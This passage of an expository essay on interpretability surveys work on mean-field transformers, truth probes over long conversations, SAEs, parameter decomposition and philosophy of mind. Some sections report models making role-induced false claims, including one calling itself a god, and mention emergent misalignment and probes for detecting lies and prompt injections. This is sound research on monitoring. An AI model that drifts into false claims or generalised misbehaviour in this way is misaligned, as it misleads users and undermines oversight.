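*A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2025) combines several of these results. It studies long texts in which β increases with the number of tokens, partly because developers of models such as Llama 4 and Qwen 3 have adjusted the sharpness of attention for long contexts.

In the alignment phase, which takes about the same time whatever β is, tokens move almost independently into a subspace that the query, key and value matrices determine. This may reduce the number of dimensions considerably, which would make the results for circles more relevant to large models. In the heat phase, whose length is proportional to β, the tokens either gather into clusters or spread out evenly, depending on the matrices. The phase is named after the heat equation, which runs backwards in the clustering case and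 makes concentrations sharper. If clusters form, a pairing phase follows, in which the closest two merge while the others hardly move. The length of this phase grows exponentially with β.

They prove the alignment phase under fairly general conditions. For the other two phases, they restrict the matrices further and assume that the tokens start roughly where the previous phase should have left them. They haven't proved that one phase leads to the next in a model with a finite β.

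### From the particle model to trained transformers

All of these theoretical results leave out the MLPs, which perform much of a transformer's computation and could move tokens apart again. They also use the same matrices at every layer, and most assume a single attention head. In a trained model, no single number corresponds to β, because each head's learned query and key matrices determine how sharp its attention is. Rescaling also differs in many current models, which rescale only the copy of the vector that enters each module. The vector in the residual stream can therefore grow longer, and later additions of the same size then turn it less.

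Geshkovski and colleagues looked for clustering in ALBERT XLarge v2, which suits their mathematical model because its layers share weights. They gave it a Wikipedia paragraph and measured the cosine between every pair of token representations. More pairs had a cosine near 1 in later layers, up to the last of the 24, and the trend continued when they ran the same layer 48 times. This is consistent with clustering, but it comes from one paragraph and a transformer with an unusual design.

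Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, tested a related theory that doesn't keep tokens on a sphere. In this theory, tokens either shrink towards zero or grow without limit, depending on the query, key and value matrices. When they grow, they tend to form a few groups that move in similar directions. When the researchers removed the MLPs and normalisation from a trained 24-layer model, the representations shrank or grew as predicted. They also saw groups with similar directions in the later layers of the complete model, and in GPT-2 without any constraints on its weights. The evidence for these groups comes mostly from looking at two-dimensional projections, which can make groups look more or less separate than they are.

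They then trained language models with weights constrained to favour one outcome or the other. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the test perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 33.05 for models constrained to shrink, 32.37 for ordinary models and 32.07 for models constrained to grow. The differences are small but fit the idea that a model does worse when its tokens become too alike. They don't show that the groups improve the predictions, because the constraints also changed the attention layers in other ways.

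### Discrete, temporary or both?

In the particle model, metastable clusters are discrete but temporary. During the long middle phase, tokens in the same cluster nearly coincide and the clusters are far apart, so almost any reasonable distance cut-off gives the same number of clusters. By contrast, when a continuous circle is divided into latents, the number of latents depends on the size of the dictionary. But the number of clusters is well defined only for a certain range of depths. It depends on the cut-off while the clusters are forming, and it falls by one when two of them merge.

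In this example, the units have sharp boundaries even though they come from a continuous process and eventually disappear. This weakens a possible argument for the process view, that units found in the representations must have arbitrary boundaries if every layer changes those representations. The example also shows that countable units can be temporary, so the object view could still hold if it required features to last only for the layers that use them.

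A cluster in this model differs from a feature because it is a set of positions in one text, whereas a feature should recur across many texts and stand for the same property each time. Bruno and colleagues suggest that clusters could be groups of tokens with related meanings, and that their mergers could build more abstract representations. Their simulations can't test this because the artificial tokens they use have no meanings. One test in a trained model would be to replace every representation in a cluster with the cluster's average. If the model still made the same predictions, the later layers would be using the cluster as a unit. If the predictions got much worse, the small differences within the cluster would carry information the model depends on.

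## Does a feature keep its meaning as the context grows?

A token's representation depends on the text before it as well as on the layer. A feature could stay constant through a long text in three respects. Its direction could stay the same, it could keep responding to the same property, and changing it could keep having the same effect. An SAE latent's direction is fixed after training, but the latent could still respond to one property on the first page and another on the fiftieth, or changing it could have a different effect there.

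### A probe for factuality

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. They used yes/no questions for which "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. Generic questions covered the model's identity and basic science, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" The model processed each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They then trained a linear probe to distinguish factual from non-factual answers using the model's representation at the answer token.

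To summarise the probe's readings, let φ(q, a) be its score for answer a to question q, and let a⁺ and a⁻ be the true and false answers. The margin is

Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where the sum runs over all the questions. If the true answer scores 3 and the false one −2, that question adds 5. If a conversation lowers both scores by 4, the question still adds 5, although both answers now score below zero. Its contribution becomes negative only when the false answer scores higher than the true one.

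The researchers then told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should give the opposite of the real answers, and added two examples. The margin became negative. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, as did both probes on Qwen3 14B. But Gemma's accuracy on general questions fell from 99 to 12 per cent, so the probe may have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues retrained the probe on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together. In both, they labelled the answers by whether they were actually true.

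### Reversals during a conversation

Even the retrained probe reversed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced. One was a published conversation about whether a model is conscious, and the other was a role play in which a model describes the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both, the margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" Gemma's answers also changed.

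| Questions (accuracy, %) | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

The results were similar when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin moved back and forth depending on which side was speaking. After the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies. This moved the margin much of the way back, but not above zero.

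Fiction had a much weaker effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin, and a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed it only somewhat more. So it seems to matter whether the model has been speaking as someone who makes false claims, and not only whether the context contains them. The 12B version of Gemma showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4B version showed little change.

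Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and they acknowledge that asking a question might itself change the role the model is playing. They also read the probe after the answer, so they couldn't test whether the factuality direction affects what the model says.

They therefore steered with another direction, which they found at the token before the answer. Without a conversation, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, adding it made "no" more likely. After the consciousness conversation, it had much the same effect as without a conversation. Adding the same direction can therefore have opposite effects in different contexts, and steering that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

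### Did the direction change its meaning?

One explanation for the reversal is that the direction represents factuality at first, but the conversation changes what it represents. Another is that it always represented something else, such as what the model's current role would assert, which matches the truth when the model is playing an honest assistant.

The results for generic questions favour the role explanation. The readings for generic answers didn't reverse, as they would have if the conversation had reversed the direction's meaning. The role explanation fits this result because a character who claims to be a god and makes false claims about chakras can still agree that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. Similarly, the Othello network represents pieces as "mine" and "yours". If a probe for "black" were trained only on positions where black is about to move, its readings would reverse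 on white's turn, even though the network's feature had kept its meaning.

"What the role takes to be true" fits the retrained probe better than "what the role would assert." Someone playing opposite day asserts falsehoods but still knows the real answers, and the researchers trained the probe to follow the truth in that case.

To decide between the explanations, researchers need short prompts in which the truth differs from what the role would say or believe. If the direction follows the role in these prompts, it never represented truth. If it follows the truth in every short prompt and reverses only in long conversations, a change of meaning becomes more plausible. Researchers could also look for a different direction that still tracks the truth after the conversation.

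Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran short tests of this kind on eight earlier probes, using Gemma 3 27B and two other models. Each test made truth conflict with something that usually accompanies it:

- The prompt gave examples of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them, so that the false answer became more likely than the true one.
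- The model played a character who privately believed something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but the prompt didn't ask it to express that belief.
- The prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, and the correct answer broke this rule while the wrong one followed it.

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests, and many tracked likelihood or compliance with instructions. Many also failed when the model played a character, such as a flat-earther, and the researchers put true and false answers under the same character prompt. A new linear probe, whose training data included answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three tests and separated true from false answers best during role play. These results suggest that the models still represented the truth while playing a role, and that many earlier probes had tracked something else. But the characters came from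 short system prompts, so the new probe might still fail in a long conversation.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found much less change than Lampinen and colleagues did. Llama 3.3 70B convincingly played historical figures such as Darwin, but its truth-probe readings changed little. The role did have some effect, because false claims the person would have believed scored higher than false claims the person would have rejected. Unlike Lampinen and colleagues, the researchers placed the claims in the user's turn, but this probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because placing them in the model's turn gave similar results.

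The model had already argued for the claims in the conversations, which may matter. In *Not One Belief* (2026), researchers trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answer and applied the same probe, unchanged, after the user had spoken again. The probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept.

Unlike prompts and conversations, fine-tuning changes a model's weights and can move the direction itself. When Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on answers in a historical figure's voice, the truth-probe readings still changed little. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave more generally. In Llama 3.3 70B, the truth probes from before and after this training had a cosine similarity of about 0.58, or roughly 55 degrees apart.

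### Why SAEs treat positions as independent

Researchers who label an SAE's latents usually assume that each label holds at every position in a text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, identify a further assumption in the training objective. An SAE adds up a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty for each token separately. In Bayesian terms, the penalty expresses a prior, which is an expectation about the latents' strengths before seeing the activations. Let zₜ be the strengths at position t and R(zₜ) the penalty there. Minimising the total penalty amounts to assuming that

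P(z₁, z₂, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × exp(−λR(z₂)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

The right-hand side is a product with one factor for each position, so the positions are independent under the prior. Whether a "cosmology" latent is active at one token gives no information about whether it is active at the next. The factors also have the same form everywhere, so the expected number of active latents is the same at the fifth token as at the five-thousandth.

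Activations in language models don't behave like this. Lubana and colleagues found that activations fill more dimensions at later positions, and that the activations of the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current token's activation. Most of this isn't due to chance, since 500 random directions would capture only about 22 per cent of an arbitrary vector in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions.

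A latent can still fire on many tokens in a row under the independence assumption, because attention has already brought earlier information into each activation, but training doesn't favour this continuity. A tight limit on active latents can also break up smooth changes. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations vary locally in at least as many dimensions as there are active latents, an accurate SAE must use different sets of latents for some neighbouring activations.

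Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a predictable part and a new part:

hₜ ≈ D(pₜ + nₜ)

Here D is the dictionary, and an attention module computes pₜ from the earlier tokens, with the current token as the query. An ordinary SAE encoder then represents what is left as a sparse set of strengths, nₜ. The penalty applies only to nₜ, so the predictable part can stay similar from one token to the next.

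In stories processed by Gemma 2 2B, the predictable part was similar for tokens in the same event and different across events, whereas ordinary SAE latents mostly grouped uses of the same word. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predictable part matched the correct reading, while the SAE latents matched the misleading one. In conversations, the predictable part separated the user's words from the assistant's, so it is a plausible place to look for the model's current role. Lubana and colleagues didn't test factuality.

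In one test of causal role, Gemma received a list of words generated by a random walk on a hidden network of nine words, so each word could follow only its neighbours. Replacing one word's predictable part with another's changed the model's prediction as expected for four of the nine words. Similar edits with the other codes failed.

The method still assumes that the new parts are independent of one another. It also worked less well in a deep layer of Llama, where the new part accounted for most of the reconstruction. And the predictable part doesn't provide a short list of units. In the version that Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained on Gemma 2 2B in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, the predictable part used about 3,700 dictionary entries per token, compared with 20 for an ordinary SAE. But training doesn't require this part to be sparse, so a sparser description of the same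 information may exist.

### How long individual features last

Luo and colleagues also measured how long the signal along a latent's direction lasts after the latent fires. For ordinary SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, they calculated what fraction of the average initial rise remained τ tokens later. In natural documents, this fraction fell roughly in proportion to τ^(−0.32). In documents made by joining unrelated sentences, the exponent was about −0.9. On these fits, the signal after 100 tokens is about 23 per cent of its value after one token in natural text, but less than 2 per cent in the joined sentences. So standard latents carry information about the wider document, even though their training doesn't account for it.

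In a Persistent SAE, each latent has a state sₜ that combines its previous state with its new activation aₜ:

sₜ = λsₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

Here λ is a memory coefficient, unrelated to the sparsity penalty. The decoder rebuilds the model's activation from these states. Training gives a latent a higher λ if carrying its state forward helps reconstruct later activations. The table shows how much of an old state remains if the latent receives no new activation.

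| Latent | λ | Left after 1 token | After 5 tokens | After 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical latent, Pythia 160M | 0.13 | 13% | under 0.01% | almost none |
| 95th percentile, Pythia 160M | 0.46 | 46% | 2% | almost none |
| Ethnic diversity and discrimination, Pythia 160M | 0.70 | 70% | 17% | 0.1% |
| Cosmology, Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | 92% | 65% | 18% |

Most latents therefore lose their state almost immediately, and even the cosmology latent would lose nearly all of its state within about 50 tokens. If such a latent stays active throughout a long article, the text or the model's own activations must keep renewing it. Larger models tended to have longer timescales, with the median λ rising from 0.125 in Pythia 160M to 0.338 in Pythia 12B. These timescales don't seem to be an artifact of the set-up, since they barely depended on the starting values of λ, and lengthening the training passages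 from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median only from 0.122 to 0.151.

Fast latents often responded to particular strings, such as "all of", and slow ones to broad subjects. In Gemma, a probe for the subject of a text reached an AUROC of 0.80 using the slowest 1 per cent of latents, compared with 0.56 using a random 1 per cent. But λ measures how long a latent's state lasts, not whether its meaning stays the same. A slow latent could stay active throughout a conversation while the property it tracks changes.

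Luo and colleagues' steering experiment is some evidence that a direction can keep its effect as the context grows. They used Gemma 2 2B to check transcripts of an AI agent for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. From the slow latents, they built a direction that, at the end of the suspicious passage, distinguished transcripts with an injection from those without one. Adding this direction made Gemma more likely to flag the transcript at every distance they tested, up to 350 tokens after the passage, while directions from ordinary SAE latents had small or even negative effects. The transcripts all came from one agent model. Gemma also only read them, so the experiment didn't test whether taking on a role, as in the chakras conversation, could reverse the direction's effect.

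## Can the units be defined by what the network computes?

A model's weights stay fixed while its activations change with the context. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises the argument for studying the weights instead of the activations, which is that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, they are a natural place to look for those mechanisms. The paper belongs to a line of work that treats a unit as an operation, such as "read this direction and write that one", rather than a state. Neurons and attention heads are poor candidates for these units because many of them are polysemantic, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers therefore have to work out for themselves how to divide the network into units.

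### Addition on a clock

The best-understood example is a small transformer trained on modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. A clock does this with p = 12, since five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out that such a network turns each number into an angle. On the clock, 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2. The network stores the angles α and β as sines and cosines, and combines them using

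cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and a similar identity for the sine. It then gives a possible answer at angle γ the score cos(α + β − γ), which is highest for the right answer. Trained networks usually do this at several frequencies at once, so that adding 1 turns one hand by a small angle and another by a larger one.

The identity needs multiplication, which ReLU neurons can't do directly, and researchers have revised their account of how the MLP does this. Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that some networks add the two points on the circle instead. The result points along the average angle, (α + β)/2, or in the opposite direction. For 9 and 5, the average is 210 degrees. For 1 and 1, which also make 2, it is 30 degrees, which is the opposite direction. The MLP therefore has to treat opposite directions alike, which it can do by doubling the angle.

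In 2024, Yip and colleagues explained how the neurons double it. Let u be the average angle. Each neuron has a preferred angle φ and computes roughly ReLU(cos(u − φ)), times a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. The next matrix multiplies each neuron's output by a weight such as cos 2φ. If the preferred angles are spread evenly around the circle, the sum over neurons approximates the integral

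∫ ReLU(cos(u − φ)) cos 2φ dφ = ⅔ cos 2u = ⅔ cos(α + β)

Each neuron contributes one slice of the area under a curve. Five evenly spaced neurons would approximate the integral to within about a tenth of its largest value, and adding more would only improve the approximation. The number of neurons is therefore about as arbitrary as the number of latents that cover a circle. The rotation is a better candidate for a unit because it has a specific function in the algorithm.

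### Splitting the weights

Researchers found the clock algorithm by guessing its form and checking it. Parameter decomposition looks for operations without such a guess. Its simplest unit is a rank-one matrix, uvᵀ, which takes the dot product of the input with v and writes that multiple of u. A weight matrix is a sum of these:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The same matrix can be written as a sum of simpler matrices in many ways. For example, a matrix that copies a two-dimensional vector unchanged could copy its horizontal and vertical parts separately, or copy its parts along the two diagonals. If every input is either horizontal or vertical, the first description needs one operation per input and the second needs two. Parameter decomposition favors the description that needs fewer operations.

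*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. Its components must add up to the network's original weights. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, keeps the top k, and trains those to reproduce the output on their own. A penalty on the total rank of the active components keeps them simple. Stochastic parameter decomposition, also from 2025, uses rank-one subcomponents and replaces the fixed k with a learned importance g, between 0 and 1, for each subcomponent at each token.

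Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed this into adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. During training, they multiply each subcomponent by a mask m:

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where gᵢ ≤ mᵢ ≤ 1

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to stay, while the masks can remove all or part of one with an importance of 0. Training minimises a weighted sum of five quantities:

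- the change in the network's output under random masks
- the change under masks chosen to do as much damage as possible
- the total importance of the subcomponents
- a further charge for each use of a subcomponent, which rises with how often the network needs it
- the part of the original weights that the subcomponents leave out

The main additions to the stochastic method are the damaging masks and the penalty for frequent use. The penalty favors separating operations that serve different inputs but add up to a single rank-one matrix.

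The masks also guard against memorisation. A decomposition could have one component for each training text that produces the right output for that text, like the list of twenty single pictures in the blegg example. This would work if all the unimportant components were always removed together. It fails when some of them are left in, because the components made for other texts then interfere with the output.

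Bushnaq and colleagues report that parameter decomposition recovers known mechanisms in toy models, including some that work on features in superposition or span several parts of the architecture. Earlier researchers had used the method to find induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in a toy transformer.

### Decomposing language models

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use and 205 were needed for a typical token. Many had recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it". Most attention subcomponents were spread over several heads. One pair directed attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Ablating the pair's query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention, while ablating other query subcomponents barely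 changed it.

The number of subcomponents in use was also stable. When the researchers raised the number available from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count) remained in use. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the latents they were given. This is some of the best evidence that a network has a definite number of units.

But training runs with different seeds didn't produce the same subcomponents. On average, the closest match between runs had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for the vectors that subcomponents read and 0.48 for those they write. Per-layer transcoders reached 0.81 with their usual training, but only 0.44 when trained on the model's final output, as VPD is. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that there may be a space of equally good decompositions. If so, two runs could produce different units even when they produce the same number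 of them.

The line between important and unimportant subcomponents isn't sharp either. With only the important ones active, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12 per cent of its training. The researchers also searched for damaging masks, which could weaken only subcomponents that the method had not marked as fully important. A 20-step search changed the output moderately (a divergence of 0.83), but a 320-step search changed it drastically (a divergence of 40). Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because a determined search can exploit interference that hardly matters in practice. They suggest deciding how much robustness is enough by considering which ablations researchers are likely to perform, which makes the boundary depend partly on the researchers' purpose.

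Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, reached larger models by tying each weight component to an activation feature. One sparse code has to both rebuild the activations and determine which weight components are active. They decomposed all 72 matrices in GPT-2 Small, and one matrix each in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, the largest model in these studies.

To test interpretability, a language model had to pick the odd one out among five examples, four of which activated the same component. For Cao and colleagues' components in Qwen, it succeeded 57 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for VPD's components and 20 per cent for guessing. Removing the components most relevant to a feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, while VPD did no better than random removal. However, Cao and colleagues set the number of components and the average number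 active in advance, and they left out the requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination. They also use activation features to choose among the many possible decompositions of a matrix, so their components can't independently confirm that those features are real.

### What stays the same between runs

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, accepts that training runs produce different weights and looks for what they share. An algorithmic core is a small subspace of the activations that is both necessary and sufficient for a task. To find one, Schiffman records the activations for many inputs in a matrix H, after subtracting their average, and the sensitivity of the task's outputs to those activations in a matrix J. He then factorises the product

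HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ

where the values in Σ show which patterns are both active and relevant to the output. Mapping the strongest patterns in U back into activation space gives the core. A core is sufficient if the network still performs the task when only the core remains, and necessary if removing it reduces performance to near chance.

These tests don't guarantee that the network uses everything in a core. In the three-unit network that illustrated the subspace illusion, the units held x, 0 and x, and only the third affected the output. This method would return the direction (1, 0, 1), which passes both tests even though the first unit doesn't affect the output.

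Schiffman first trained three small transformers to predict a sequence of four symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The networks' weights were almost unrelated, and their three-dimensional cores lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. But a linear map could convert one core's coordinates into another's almost exactly. He also fitted a matrix to how each core's state changed from one symbol to the next, and the eigenvalues of these matrices closely matched those of the process that generated the sequences. Eigenvalues don't depend on the coordinates used, so they can match even when the directions differ.

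The matching structure may come from the task more than from any shared unit. Four points in general position span three dimensions, and any code that gives each symbol its own such point would produce the same eigenvalues. Schiffman himself suggests that cores may reflect the process behind the data.

In modular addition with p = 53, all three networks learned rotations, but not the same ones, and the number of rotations changed with further training. Under weight decay, which penalises large weights, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of rotations approached the maximum of 26. Using more rotations reduces the penalty. One rotation with strength 1 has a penalty of 1² = 1, while two equally useful rotations with strength 0.5 have a total penalty of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but breaking the network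 required removing many more. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after the networks had learned the task, the cores stayed compact. So the number of rotations depends on how training proceeds, even though the algorithm stays the same.

He also found a core for subject–verb agreement in six language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 32B. In each model, the core was a single direction in a late layer. In one example, flipping the activation along this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Readings along these directions on the same prompts correlated between model families at 0.62 to 0.94. A single direction is a much simpler description than the 147 agreement latents in Pythia 70M, but Schiffman looked only for directions that affect one score, the preference for plural over singular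 verbs. Researchers therefore have to choose a task before they can identify its core.

### More than one circuit

When two parts of a network do the same job, they may use different algorithms. Suppose a network should output 1 if exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1. It has four hidden units: P is 1 if at least one bit is 1, Q if both are, R if only a is, and S if only b is. The network computes

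½(P − Q) + ½(R + S)

and answers 1 if the total exceeds 0.25. If we delete R and S, it still gets every case right, apparently by computing "at least one but not both". If we delete P and Q instead, it also gets every case right, apparently by computing "only a or only b". Each pair is sufficient and neither is necessary.

VPD's stricter condition narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. When both bits are 1, Q must count as important, because removing Q and leaving P would give the wrong answer. When only a is 1, either P or R is enough. The penalty for frequent use would favour R, which is used for fewer inputs, but that preference comes from the method. We can say that this network runs both algorithms because we built it that way, but a search for the smallest sufficient circuit would report only one.

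In 2025, Méloux and colleagues showed that small trained networks have this problem too. Several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, and several algorithms can fit the same network. The problem arises whether researchers isolate a circuit and then interpret it, or propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network, and it doesn't require unrestricted alignment maps.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without first specifying that interpretation. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate equivalence, they make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit. They check how often a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other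 network, allowing for linear transformations. The score is 1 if the variant is closer only half the time and 0 if it is always closer.

They tested the method on hand-coded transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. The scores showed degrees of similarity between the algorithms. Variants of the same algorithm scored highly, the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 as a group, and comparisons between sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01.

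The method gave a more mixed result for sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.73 and 0.92 when compared within their own families, but only 0.13 when compared with each other. Schiffman, however, found similar small cores for this task in GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. A matrix that described how one model's early core affected its late core predicted 60 per cent of the corresponding change in a second model, while the second model's own matrix predicted 77 per cent. He didn't test Pythia, and he compared small subspaces chosen for the task, so both results can be right.

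Whether two networks use the same algorithm also depends on how much detail the description includes. Sun and Toneva tie each interpretation to a level of abstraction because a definition without one gives pathological results. Two networks that add numbers by rotating around a clock at different frequencies share an algorithm in one sense, but no linear map converts one rotation into the other, so Sun and Toneva's method would probably classify them as different. The method also requires a circuit for each network before it can make variants, and a network may have several circuits.

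### Networks with built-in features

Another option is to build a network whose units researchers know in advance. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) distinguish three uses of "feature". Representational features are the directions an SAE returns. Computational features are the active components on which later computation depends. Conceptual features are properties of the data, such as being a noun. Researchers often hope that an SAE's directions match both the computational and the conceptual features, but directions that match concepts may not match the components the network computes with.

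The ParityTransformer puts a bottleneck before every MLP. The bottleneck replaces the incoming vector with a sparse sum of directions from a fixed list, so the MLP can use only the features in that sum. A simple rule generates most of the directions from their numbers in the list, written in binary. Each coordinate depends on a chosen set of digits, and it is positive if those digits contain an even number of ones and negative otherwise. Feature 5, for instance, is 101 in binary, so a coordinate that depends on the first and third digits is positive, and one that depends on the first and second is negative. With a suitable choice of digits for each coordinate, any two of these directions are nearly perpendicular.

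Mack and colleagues trained ParityTransformers with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. These matched or beat ordinary transformers with SAEs at detecting concepts from a few features, and did better on absorption, steering and fine-grained interventions. But the larger one needed 20 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.81, while an ordinary transformer of the same size reached 2.83 with 3 billion. Mack and colleagues estimate that training a ParityTransformer to similar ability takes 8 to 14 times as much compute.

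These models show that a transformer can model language with discrete features feeding its MLPs, but they don't show that ordinary transformers work this way. The bottleneck's large disadvantage is weak evidence that they don't, since ordinary training may benefit from codes that the bottleneck rules out, but it could also reflect an imperfect method for selecting features. The good interpretability scores are hard to use as evidence for the object view, because the researchers fixed the directions before training. Training then gave those directions meanings, so clear meanings can result from imposing a sparse code as well as from discovering one.

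Even here, the number of features was open to interpretation. Each entry in the list can have a positive or negative strength, and the two signs usually had unrelated meanings, so Mack and colleagues counted each entry as two features.

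## When does a pattern count as real?

Mack and colleagues had to decide what to count as one feature even though they had fixed their network's directions beforehand. Philosophers faced a similar problem in 1990 when looking for separate beliefs in a network of 21 units.

### Beliefs without separate parts

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon, in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), argued that everyday talk about beliefs assumes they are functionally discrete, meaning that one belief can have an effect on a given occasion while a similar one has none. In their example, Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and believes she can do either at her office. Each belief could have led her to go there, but it makes sense to ask which one did.

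Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. They then trained a second network on the same statements plus "fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and no single part of the second network stored the extra statement. Since every weight helped to store many statements, it seemed to make no sense to ask which stored statement had caused an answer. They concluded that if human memory works this way, people don't have beliefs as we ordinarily think of them. A similar argument would rule out features in any transformer that doesn't divide into separately active parts.

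Andy Clark replied in *Connectionist Minds* (1990) that individual weights are the wrong level to look at. His example was NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. Its designers had averaged the hidden activations for each pairing of a letter with a sound, then grouped similar averages into progressively larger clusters. The two largest clusters were vowels and consonants, and networks with different starting weights produced almost the same tree of clusters. So networks can share higher-level states even when their weights have little in common. But the number of clusters depends on where the tree is cut, from two near the top to dozens near the bottom, so the tree doesn't determine how many states there are.

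Activations last only while a network processes an input, whereas a sleeping person still believes that dogs have fur. In a 1995 reply, Paul Smolensky defended the view that beliefs are mathematical properties of the weights. For example, a network with no hidden units might answer "true" to a statement with the code p whenever w · p is positive, where w is the network's weight vector. If p is (1, 1), the weight vectors (1, 0.5) and (0.2, 2) both give that answer, with dot products of 1.5 and 2.2. So does every other weight vector on the same side of the line w₁ + w₂ = 0. Storing the statement is therefore a definite property of the whole weight vector, although neither weight stores it alone.

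The statements still interfere with one another. With 16 inputs, only 16 codes can be perpendicular, so adding a seventeenth statement's code to the weights must change the network's response to at least one of the others. SAE latents look discrete, each either on or off for a given input, because the encoder's threshold creates the "off" state.

### Noisy bar codes

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) drops the requirement for separate parts. Dennett regards beliefs as patterns in behaviour, which we use when we predict what people will do from what they think and want. He says that a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described in less space than a complete list would take, whether or not anyone has found that description.

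His main example is a picture with ten rows of 90 dots. In each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, which makes stripes like those of a bar code. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Dennett printed versions with between 1 and 50 per cent noise. If noise reverses a share e of the dots at random, we can state the stripes and then correct the exceptions. The corrections take about

900 × [−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)]

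bits.

| Dots reversed | Bits for the corrections |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

If stating the stripes takes 40 bits, this description is shorter than the full list until the noise reaches about 38 per cent. Beyond that point, the stripes no longer count as a pattern in the picture, even though they were there before the noise was added.

Dennett then imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who see different patterns in the same data and accept different amounts of noise. Suppose Brown's pattern takes 40 bits to state and gets 10 per cent of the dots wrong, while Jones's takes 200 bits and gets 5 per cent wrong. Adding the bits needed to correct the wrong dots brings the totals to 462 for Brown and 458 for Jones. Both could make money by betting on new data from the same source, although they would sometimes bet differently. Dennett sees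 no further fact that would make one pattern real and the other a mistake.

A small SAE dictionary is like Brown's pattern and a large one is like Jones's. If both compress the activations, both describe real patterns by this criterion. But compression is a low standard for a feature. The columns in Grindrod's analogy would count as real patterns in the ink, and a regularity in the activations could count as real even if no later layer used it.

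### Two sets of axes

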